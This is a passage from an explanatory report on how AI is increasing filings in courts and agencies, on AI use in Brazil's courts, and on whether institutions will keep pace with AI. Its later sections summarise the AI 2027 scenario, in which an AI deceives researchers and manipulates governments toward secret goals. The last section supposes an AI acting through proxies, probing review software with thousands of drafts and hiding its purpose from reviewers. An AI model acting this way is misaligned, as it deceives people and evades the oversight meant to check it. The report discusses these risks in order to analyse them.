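*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found almost the same increase in about 2.8 million federal filings. The share of plaintiffs without lawyers rose from 11.3% before ChatGPT's release to 16.9% after it, and reached 22.3% in the last quarter of fiscal 2025.

The study then examined 12,842 pro se complaints, mostly to see what happened to those that looked AI-written. It scored each one on how even its sentence lengths were, how often it used words typical of AI and how varied its vocabulary was. Some people wrote like this before ChatGPT existed, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted their share. After this adjustment, 13.9% of the later complaints that weren't written on standard court forms showed signs of AI.

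The complaints with signs of AI had more legal citations, about 6 per thousand words compared with 4.4 in the others, but they did worse. Judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others, and 47.8% ended before the defendant answered, compared with 39%. Plaintiffs won so rarely in both groups that the study couldn't show a difference in win rates.

Shah and Levy, by contrast, found little change in how pro se cases end. Among cases that closed within 180 days, dismissals rose from about 60% to 63% and settlements from 20% to 23%. The two findings are compatible, because if about 14% of complaints come from AI and judges dismiss those at a rate 7.5 percentage points higher, the overall dismissal rate rises by only about one point.

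The true gap may also be smaller than 7.5 points. Cohen-Sasson's outcomes cover only finished cases, as the paper acknowledges. Signs of AI are more common in recent complaints, and the recent cases that have already finished are the ones that ended quickly, often by dismissal. Shah and Levy designed their 180-day method to prevent this problem.

### Whether AI caused the increase

Shah and Levy do not claim that AI caused the rise in the pro se share. Everyone with an internet connection got the same models at the same time, so there was no similar group without AI for comparison. They could compare the new filings only with filings from the previous two decades, when the share barely changed.

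Zhang and colleagues, who work for micro1, a company that publishes tests of legal AI, used prisoners as a comparison group because they also file many cases without lawyers but presumably have much less access to chatbots. Across 89 federal districts, the share of cases filed without a lawyer by people outside prison had risen by 6.6 percentage points relative to prisoners by fiscal 2025, or 5.7 after allowing for an earlier trend. A change in how a local court records its cases can't explain the difference, since it would affect both groups, but hardship outside prison could.

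The main objection to blaming AI for the rise in pro se filings is that debt could also explain it. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points to rising household debt, which reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025. People who fall behind on debts get sued, and they can't afford lawyers. By its count, pro se filings also rose 42% in four years after the 2008 financial crisis. In Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts says no one has been able to show whether AI brings cases that would otherwise have stayed out of court.

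Debt probably explains some of the rise, but several facts suggest it isn't the main cause. If creditors were suing more people who couldn't afford lawyers, the number of pro se defendants should have risen, but it fell. The share of pro se litigants with a fee waiver, which courts give to people who can't afford to file, also fell, from 42.3% to 35.9%. Economic distress should also have increased cases in California's small claims courts, where the complaint is a one-page form that people can fill out without AI, but Zhang and colleagues found no rise there.

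Georgetown Law's other explanation, which is harder to dismiss, is that the Trump administration cut back the federal bodies that sue on behalf of ordinary people in 2025, which may have left more people to sue for themselves. In the comparison with prisoners, about 5 of the 6.6 points came in fiscal 2025, most of which was after Trump took office. But the overall pro se share had already risen from 11.4% to 14.5% the year before. AI therefore probably accounts for much of the increase, though nobody has shown how much.

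AI text in a complaint doesn't show that AI caused the lawsuit, because the plaintiff might have sued anyway. Detectors can also be unreliable. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. Shah and Levy's detector seems to have been better adjusted, since it flagged only one of 800 complaints from before 2023. The Stanford researchers calibrated their own method on filings with citations that AI was known to have invented. They found signs of AI in more than a third of the 2026 complaints they examined from Santa Clara County, California. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that this figure excludes debt collection cases.

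State courts matter more than federal ones here because they handle over 90% of American cases. Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts* reports 12.5 million civil filings in 2023, up from 11.3 million in 2022. Contract disputes drove the rise, and court administrators don't know whether AI contributed.

### The work that each filing creates

Somebody has to read and answer what an AI writes. A defence lawyer told Strom that an employment case against a self-represented litigant costs about 10% to 15% more than a typical one, because these litigants file more motions and demand larger settlements. One litigant opened an appeal with a 456-page brief that consisted mostly of motions from the lower court.

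Invented citations add to courts' work. By April 2026 Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, had counted more than 1,200 instances of courts penalising people for AI-generated errors, OPB reported. AI can help find false citations, but it raises many false alarms. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5 caught 84% of them, but its combined score for catching errors and avoiding false alarms implies that about six in ten of its warnings were wrong. It also needed an average of 15 steps per excerpt. Newer models should do better, though a checker without access to paid legal databases still won't be able to look up some cases.

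*How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* reports that one federal judge, Braswell, and many of her colleagues find AI-assisted cases easier to rule on, even if there are more of them. A badly organised handwritten complaint can take a long time to understand. AI also lets people bring serious claims that lawyers turn down. Nan Zhong told Law360 that he had approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations before suing four universities over his son's rejection. He used AI to defeat part of a motion to dismiss.

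Courts can also restrict people who abuse the system. In November 2026 a Florida appeals court banned a disbarred lawyer from filing pro se in his case after he allegedly flooded the trial court with documents, many of them AI-generated (Hill, 2026, *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*). In October a British Columbia judge warned litigants that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to such filings (Mach, 2026, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*). These measures work against one persistent person but are much less useful against thousands of new litigants. Cohen-Sasson found that 79% of the complaints with signs of AI came from people who hadn't appeared in the sample before.

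### Comments, objections and information requests

Outside the courts, the evidence of induced demand (extra filings that appear because filing has become cheaper) consists mostly of examples. Shah and Levy begin with the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, which received five times its usual number of submissions in early 2023 and temporarily stopped accepting them, something a public agency usually can't do.

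An agency can sometimes handle a large number of comments in bulk, however, because it needs to answer a repeated argument only once. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million that one college student submitted using ordinary software. The commission still voted for the repeal seven months after proposing it.

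Language models make this harder because they can produce a different argument each time. An agency's experts could have to work through a thousand comments that each raise a plausible technical point. Software could help with the replies, but a court might later overturn the rule if an expert missed a single important comment.

Planning objections raise the same problem on a smaller scale. In November 2025 the Guardian reported on Objector, a £45 British service that uses AI to find grounds for opposing a planning application and write the letter. If fifty neighbours all complain about traffic, the planning officer can answer them together, but one letter that identifies a real legal defect can delay the project for months. Neighbours who could never have afforded a planning lawyer may now find such defects.

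Information requests are the hardest of the three to handle in bulk. Under the US Freedom of Information Act, an agency normally has 20 working days to respond to a request. Someone with a chatbot can write thirty requests in an afternoon, and each may require staff to search a different set of files. Staff must then remove private or secret material before releasing anything. AI can speed up the search, but officials can't take back a page they release by mistake.

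### Brazil's courts and their own AI

Brazil has the best national data on courts that use AI under heavy demand. Its courts were overloaded long before chatbots. Campos (2026), in *Morosidade é desafio para o Judiciário*, reports that new cases rose 61% over 16 years while the number of judges rose only 18%, to 16,108. The government itself is one of the main litigants, especially in tax collection and disputes over benefits. CNJ (2025), the National Council of Justice, which oversees the courts, compares them with Europe's:

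| | Brazil | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| New cases per 100 people | 18.55 | 4.44 |
| Closed cases per 100 people | 21.07 | 4.48 |
| Pending cases per 100 people | 37.93 | 2.58 |
| Closed cases as a share of new ones | 113.6% | 100.9% |
| Time to clear the backlog if no new cases came | 1 year 10 months | 7 months |

By 2023, 62 Brazilian courts had a total of 140 AI and automation projects, according to *AI and Judicial Productivity*, a study of the MIDAS tool in Fortaleza. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice lists several of the better-known systems. VICTOR, at the Supreme Federal Court, matches incoming appeals to legal questions the court has already taken up. The Superior Court of Justice uses Sócrates to group similar appeals and a newer system, STJ Logos, to analyse appeals and draft text. RADAR, in Minas Gerais state, finds repeated cases so that judges can decide them together.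 Many of Brazil's cases raise the same question about the same bank charge or benefit, so grouping them can save far more time than drafting each ruling faster.

Brazil's courts have reduced their backlog. In 2023 they received 35.3 million cases, closed 35 million and had 83.8 million pending, according to CNJ's *The Justice 4.0 Program* (2025). In 2024 they closed nearly 14% more cases than they received. Portulans Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian Courts* (2025) puts the backlog at around 79 million, about 6% below the 2023 figure.

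This was not due to AI alone. In February 2024 the National Council of Justice told judges to close tax-collection cases worth less than R$10,000 if nothing useful had happened in them for over a year and there was no prospect of payment. Tax collection makes up a large part of the backlog, so the rule removed many cases without any need for software to read them. As with American permits, changing the rules probably saved more time than following them faster.

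Even with this help, the courts closed only about 2.5 more cases per 100 people than they received, while their backlog was 38 cases per 100 people. At that pace, they would need 15 years to clear the backlog and ten to reduce it to the European level of seven months' worth of work.

Faster work at one stage can also move the queue to the next. In the state of Bahia, the lower courts closed 109.8 cases for every 100 they received, while the appeals court closed only 82.8, according to TJBA's *Resumo Estatistico Mensal* (2026). A litigant may get a first ruling sooner and then wait longer for the appeal. The figures don't show whether AI caused the imbalance, but *AI and Judicial Productivity* warns that higher output may only shift the bottleneck.

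Litigants are automating as well. Chambers' *The AI Arms Race in the Courts* describes consumer disputes in Brazil in which companies meet automated claims with automated responses. A judge still has to decide these disputes. According to Ferrari's *Brazilian Choices in Regulating Generative AI*, rules from 2025 require judges to have training before using AI and make them fully responsible for decisions that private AI tools support. A judge who takes that responsibility seriously has to read the draft, which limits how fast the judge can work. The public also needs to know how the tools work, and Portulans Institute says that a lack of information about them makes outside supervision difficult.

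### When courts can keep up

A court keeps up with rising filings if AI cuts the work per case enough to offset the increase. Total US federal civil filings rose about 14%, so a tool that cut the work on every case by 13% would offset the rise. The tool for checking debt cases in Los Angeles saved twice that percentage, and Worledge and colleagues found savings of up to 34% on the legal requirements that involved the most searching.

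The pro se cases are much harder to absorb. If the work they create has grown as fast as their docket entries, courts would need to cut the work per entry by 61% to return to the earlier workload. That figure is probably too pessimistic, because some entries take a clerk only a few seconds. Even so, a tool that saves a quarter of the time could be enough for the court as a whole but not for the staff who handle pro se complaints.

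Courts have the best chance of keeping up with more filings where many cases raise the same question, a fee discourages weak claims, and mistakes are easy to correct. They will struggle where each case depends on disputed facts, because the judge has to hear both sides, and each can now submit more to read. The AI arbitrator for construction disputes avoids part of this problem because it is used only in cases without live witnesses.

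American courts are also using AI for their own work, but cautiously. Saxena (2026) reports in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* that over 60% of federal judges have used it at least once. Shah and Levy say that current guidance forbids federal judges to draft opinions with it. They suggest relaxing that rule, sending more simple cases to magistrate judges, who assist the main federal judges, or creating a new lower court that sorts the simplest cases mostly with AI. The new court could bring the largest gain, but the simplest cases include civil rights complaints, and a plaintiff whose complaint is wrongly rejected may have no other remedy.

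Adding judges would avoid that risk, but it is slow. A court can give all its judges a new tool in the same week, whereas a new federal judge needs a post that only Congress can create, years of legal experience and the Senate's approval. Congress last carried out a comprehensive expansion in 1990. In 2024, after judges had asked for help with their caseloads, both chambers passed a bill to add 66 judgeships over about a decade. The House didn't vote until after the presidential election, when it was clear that Donald Trump would fill the first posts, and President Biden vetoed the bill.

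## Arguments over whether institutions will keep pace with AI

Almost everyone in this debate agrees that courts and agencies are slow today, but they disagree about whether that would last once AI became much more capable. Some expect institutions to keep limiting how fast change happens, some expect technology to advance faster than institutions can respond unless they use AI themselves, and some expect governments to remove obstacles because they fear losing to a rival. Nobody has yet seen an economy transformed by AI, so much of the case on every side rests on argument, though past behaviour provides some evidence. Governments usually adopt new tools years late, but they have sometimes created a faster process within days for a project they wanted.

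### The case that institutions will set the pace

The best-known version of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products, and deciding to use them. Each stage can only move so fast, so a better model doesn't quickly change how a hospital or court works. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal, but slowly, and they expect AI's largest effects to take decades. They also expect controlling AI to become a growing share of people's work, which would keep human review in many processes.

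*Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, asks whether anyone can develop human-level AI in an "ivory tower". Slow adoption will slow AI development if AI has to learn a job by doing it in real workplaces. But if it can learn most of what it needs inside a data centre, it could become very capable while agencies are still running their first pilots.

The evidence so far is mixed. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, report rapid progress on tasks whose results are easy to check. But when they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

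That November 2026 article also updates the original position. It stresses that AI is transformative and expects its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but Kapoor and colleagues still think that human and organisational change will set the pace. They also criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed. For example, they call the observation that clinical trials, not drug discovery, limit the supply of new medicines only the "starting point". The next question is how to make the trials faster, perhaps by replacing some tests with computer simulations.

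They are therefore forecasting how slowly institutions will reform, and they hope to speed that reform up. They base their estimate of decades largely on earlier technologies, which may be a poor guide to exact timing. Brookings' *A blueprint for technology governance in the post pandemic world* notes that each industrial revolution has spread faster than the one before.

### The case that institutions will fall behind

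In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse conclude that a century of technological progress could fit into less than a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that the computing power available to run AI grows about 2.5-fold a year and that models become about 10 times cheaper to run each year, so the amount of AI work could grow 25-fold a year. If AI ever did as much research as all human scientists, it could do 25 times as much a year later.

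One thought experiment compresses the events of 1925 to 2025 into ten years to show how faster change would affect decision-making. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been very different and much riskier.

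AI advisers could help governments make good decisions, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think human brains and institutional schedules would still limit them. Politicians serve terms of several years, and treaties can take years to negotiate. They also point out that British and American civil servants in sensitive posts can't easily use the best models available to the public. Governments could revise or waive the rules responsible, agree confidentiality terms with AI companies and start training staff now.

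The two camps therefore agree that institutions are slow, but they disagree about how much technology has to wait for them. Slow institutions would delay the benefits of a new power plant, because it needs a permit before it can operate. A new cyberweapon can be used without a permit, so slow institutions would delay only the response to it.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain why they find little middle ground between their view and the *AI 2027* scenario. There is some common ground on permits, however, because in *AI 2027* new medicines pass through the US drug regulator at "unprecedented (but still excruciatingly slow) speed" even after superhuman AI has begun to transform the economy.

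### The case that rivalry will open fast lanes

The researcher Carl Shulman argues that competition between governments would push them to adapt to AI in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, a 2024 interview. He accepts that cities such as New York and San Francisco block a lot of construction, at great cost. But he argues that if AI and robots made building far more profitable, a government that allowed it would gain enormously. Only one government would have to allow it and become a "regulatory haven". Shulman thinks the United Arab Emirates would permit what America prohibited if doing so could raise its income a hundredfold. Other governments would then have to follow or fall behind.

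Shulman also explains why a short delay could matter so much. If a robot workforce doubled 12 times in a year, a country with a one-year lead would have 4,096 times as many robots as it started with. It might use them to claim unowned resources, such as those in space, and the latecomer might never catch up. The doubling rate is hypothetical, and no industry comes close to it.

In *AI 2027*, the rivalry is between the United States and China. An American AI persuades the US military that China is building terrifying weapons, and Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing. By 2028 both governments have created special economic zones where AI plans production and "red tape is waived". The zones help the AI achieve its own secret goals.

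Scott Alexander, who worked on the scenario, writes in Astral Codex Ten that a government could create one of the zones by giving the AI some empty desert to fill with factories. But human workers would probably have to build the first robots in existing car plants in ordinary cities, so a zone might at first cover only a few blocks of Detroit.

Alexander also argues that if full automation gave one country 50% annual growth and half-hearted automation gave its rival 25%, delaying for more than a year or so would be "slow-motion national suicide". If the two economies started at the same size, the slower one would be about 1.5% smaller after 30 days, 17% after a year and 60% after five years. This is a strong reason for governments to shorten reviews that take years, but a much weaker reason to abolish a month's public notice.

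In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu expect incentives to overcome most restrictions. They judge it "unlikely" that regulation will prevent the world economy from growing by 30% a year, though they think it may delay such growth. They expect AI regulation to be more like nuclear arms control, which has been only partly effective, than like the regulation of nuclear power.

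They also explain why the last tasks to be automated would be the most valuable. This suggests that today's delays may be a poor guide to future ones. A permit that takes two years matters little if the factory takes five years to design and build. If AI cut the other work to six months, the same permit would account for most of the wait, and everyone involved would have more reason to speed it up.

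AI companies use the rivalry argument too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper that criticises giving up safety oversight to win a race, quotes OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage" will send AI development to places with fewer rules. Companies that want lighter regulation have an obvious interest in saying this. It could still be true, but the past actions of companies and governments are better evidence than companies' statements about what they will do.

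### How quickly governments adopt AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission launched its own chatbot 33 months later, and the Food and Drug Administration took about 30 months to announce its first completed pilot of AI-assisted review. Even instant solar permits, which need no advanced AI, took local governments a median of nearly two years to pilot.

If AI work grew 25-fold a year, it would grow about 7,000-fold in 33 months. An agency with a 33-month lag would face applicants who had far more AI than it did. But the growth rate is a projection, and later lags may be shorter, because an agency that has already approved a chatbot can often switch to a newer model without starting again.

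Adoption can also speed up suddenly after a slow start. The US Government Accountability Office found that selected federal agencies reported 32 uses of generative AI in 2023 and 282 in 2024, though these counts don't show whether anyone received a decision sooner.

A government can also order adoption. In June 2026 China began a national programme to put humanoid robots into factories, hospitals and shops, according to the Wilson Center's *The Deployment Gap*. Provincial governments and state-owned companies have to set up real workplaces for the robots and measure how well they perform. China aims to be able to deploy tens of thousands of robots by the end of the year. These are targets, and the programme covers robots rather than permits, but it is a real case of a government pushing its institutions to adopt AI instead of waiting for each to decide.

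### Fast lanes that governments have already opened

Urgency and competition have produced fast lanes before:

| Case | Main pressure | What happened quickly | What still took time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willow Run bomber factory, 1940s | War | Ford was making a bomber an hour three years after the government's request | Building and staffing the factory |
| Uber's self-driving cars, 2016 | Competition between US states | Uber moved its tests from California to Arizona within days | Making the cars safe |
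| Covid-19 vaccines, 2020 | Pandemic | The US authorised the first one 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome | Large trials, including about two months of safety follow-up |

Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten that Willow Run had nearly unlimited money and government support, talented managers and Ford's existing capacity. A superintelligence might have all of these too. *AI 2027* assumes that a superintelligence could convert industry in one year instead of three, but Alexander is sceptical of that speed. The vaccine case supports Kapoor and colleagues' view of medicine, because officials removed a lot of waiting between stages but still needed time to see how the vaccine affected people.

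Uber's self-driving car tests are the closest match to Shulman's argument. California revoked the test cars' registrations in December 2016 because Uber had refused to apply for a testing permit. Uber sent the cars to Arizona, where the governor welcomed them. In March 2018 one of them killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, and Arizona suspended the company's tests. One death can't show that self-driving cars in general are dangerous, and Kapoor and colleagues cite resistance to them as an example of protecting the status quo at the expense of safety. But Arizona's faster route to testing did let Uber avoid California's safety process.

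During the Industrial Revolution, England banned the export of certain machines and the emigration of skilled workers, but people smuggled machines and blueprints out from the 1780s to the 1840s, when the government gave up. *Explosive growth from AI automation* uses this case to show how hard it is to restrict a very profitable technology. The case is good evidence that knowledge crosses borders, but weaker evidence about permits, because having a blueprint doesn't give anyone permission to build a factory.

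Governments under pressure have created faster procedures, but mostly for particular projects they favoured, as the Interior Department did for Velvet-Wood. These exceptions fall well short of making every office fast.

### Whether one slow office can stop a project

Suppose a factory needs ten approvals, and each office has an independent 90% chance of deciding quickly. The chance that all ten do is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the project will probably be late even if most offices are fast.

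If the company can apply in five such places at once, there is an 88% chance that at least one gives all ten approvals quickly. The slow-institutions view is therefore more convincing for projects tied to one place, and the rivalry view is more convincing for projects that can move.

A company can often build a data centre or robot factory elsewhere, but a power line has to run where the customers are, and approval in the Emirates doesn't allow a company to sell a medicine to Americans. The 88% figure is also too high if the five sites are in the same country, because a slow national regulator would delay all of them.

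A company can sometimes work around a slow institution. Elon Musk's company xAI built a large data centre in Memphis in 122 days in 2024, and ran gas turbines on site while it waited for more grid power. Local residents and environmental groups objected that it was running the turbines without air permits. The county issued a permit for 15 of them in July 2025.

For an economy as a whole, the answer depends on how easily people can do without the slow part. Erdil and Besiroglu model this with a number called the elasticity of substitution, written σ. At zero, every task is essential in fixed proportions. As σ rises towards 1, more of one thing can increasingly make up for less of another. If people must still do a share f of all tasks, AI does the rest without limit, and workers move into the human tasks, the standard form of this model gives

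maximum gain in output = (1/f)^(1/(1 − σ))

If people keep 25% of tasks (f) and σ is zero, output can rise at most fourfold, the limit given by Amdahl's law. If σ is one-third, it can rise at most eightfold. If people keep only 5% of tasks, the limits are 20-fold and about 89-fold respectively. This reference calculated these limits itself. *Explosive growth from AI automation* considers it plausible that an f of 25% and a σ of one-third would prevent explosive growth, but calls both values unfavourable.

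A project that requires a permit has almost no substitute for it, since no amount of good engineering can replace the approval. The wider economy can adjust more easily, because investors can fund projects that don't need a permit.

### Delay as a safeguard

Some delay may be worth keeping because a waiting period gives people time to notice a harmful plan, ask questions and stop it. Although an AI may have thought through every objection before filing, a neighbour might still recognise the site on a map, or an employee might tell a journalist what the building is really for.

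Delaying an application improves safety only if the application reveals enough to worry someone, someone reads it during the delay, and that person can have the project stopped. Public notice of a drilling permit can meet these conditions. Leaving a file unopened in a queue for months does much less for safety.

The two endings of *AI 2027* illustrate what people could do with extra time. In one, a committee votes 6–4 to keep using an AI that researchers suspect of deceiving them, because a Chinese rival is two months behind, and humanity eventually dies out. In the other, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers question isolated copies of the AI, catch them contradicting one another and shut the system down. The endings are fiction, so they aren't evidence that a pause would work. But the useful delay in the story comes from a decision about the AI itself, before the economic zones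 exist. Slow permitting would have caused delays later, though it might still have prolonged the time the AI needed people to run its factories and power plants.

The main objection is that slow government also can't respond to fast threats. A major US rule normally takes at least four months to take effect, even if it is drafted instantly. Alexander expects that an intelligence explosion would leave no time for new safety laws, so safety would depend on a few people inside the AI companies. In that case, keeping all of the government's procedures would protect the public from badly sited factories, but it would not protect them from the AI.

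However, a government that is slow to approve things can still stop them quickly. The United States grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after its second fatal crash, in March 2019, and let it carry passengers again only after a 20-month review. The case also shows the weakness of relying on a fast stop, because officials had left the plane in service for the more than four months between the two crashes.

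Delay is most valuable before an irreversible action, and there is much less reason to wait before approving rooftop solar panels. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests an international agreement not to send probes to settle other star systems, at least for a time, so that people can first use AI to help decide how to govern settlement.

Some governments want to make human control of AI a permanent requirement. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office says that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, independent checks, and the disclosure of risks and incidents. The compact, which is still only a proposal, needn't require an official to sign every permit. People could instead set the rules,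 monitor the results and keep the power to switch a system off, which would leave far less delay than requiring them to approve each decision.

The choice depends partly on why people accept official decisions. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan asks whether legitimacy comes from procedures or competence, and contrasts "hasty adoption" with "runaway bureaucracy". People who mainly want the right answer should welcome a more accurate machine, but if they also want someone to hear them and take responsibility for the decision, even an instant, perfect answer may not satisfy them. Most people probably want some of both, and care more about being heard and having someone accountable when they stand to lose a home than when they are renewing a fishing licence.

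### Who gains from a fast lane

A fast-track process for common, low-risk permits can benefit almost anyone, including a family putting solar panels on its roof. Special zones mostly benefit the governments that host them and large investors who can choose where to build. A small business that can't move stays in the ordinary queue, and people who live near a zone may lose the chance to object.

Faster permitting would also help an AI that acts through people or companies. The law doesn't let software apply for a permit in its own name, but an AI could advise a company's director or pay someone to submit the forms. The application would have a real applicant, sound engineering and only true statements, so software that checked only whether the design met building codes would approve it. That check is enough for a solar roof, but for a biological laboratory or a factory that makes autonomous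 drones, the agency would also need to know who controlled the project and what it was for.

Even without AI, it is difficult for an agency to find out who is directing a project. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from a federal requirement to report who ultimately owns them. A list of owners would help an agency find the people behind a shell company, but not an AI whose advice those people follow. The agency could ask the person responsible to explain the project, but even an honest person might not know its real purpose.

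Automated review could also catch errors that people miss, such as those in the Los Angeles debt judgments. It might compare applications across agencies and detect that five small companies were ordering the parts of one large plant. None of the permitting tools described so far has been shown to do this.

If the applicant's AI had access to the review software, it could test thousands of drafts and submit one that passed. A more capable AI might also hide its purpose from a weaker reviewer. In *AI 2027*, older AI systems flag some of the newer one's lies, but the company ignores the warnings. An agency could make deception harder by combining automated review with evidence the applicant doesn't write, such as site inspections, suppliers' records and electricity use. Some of these checks would add days, and an inspector can't look inside a building until it is built.
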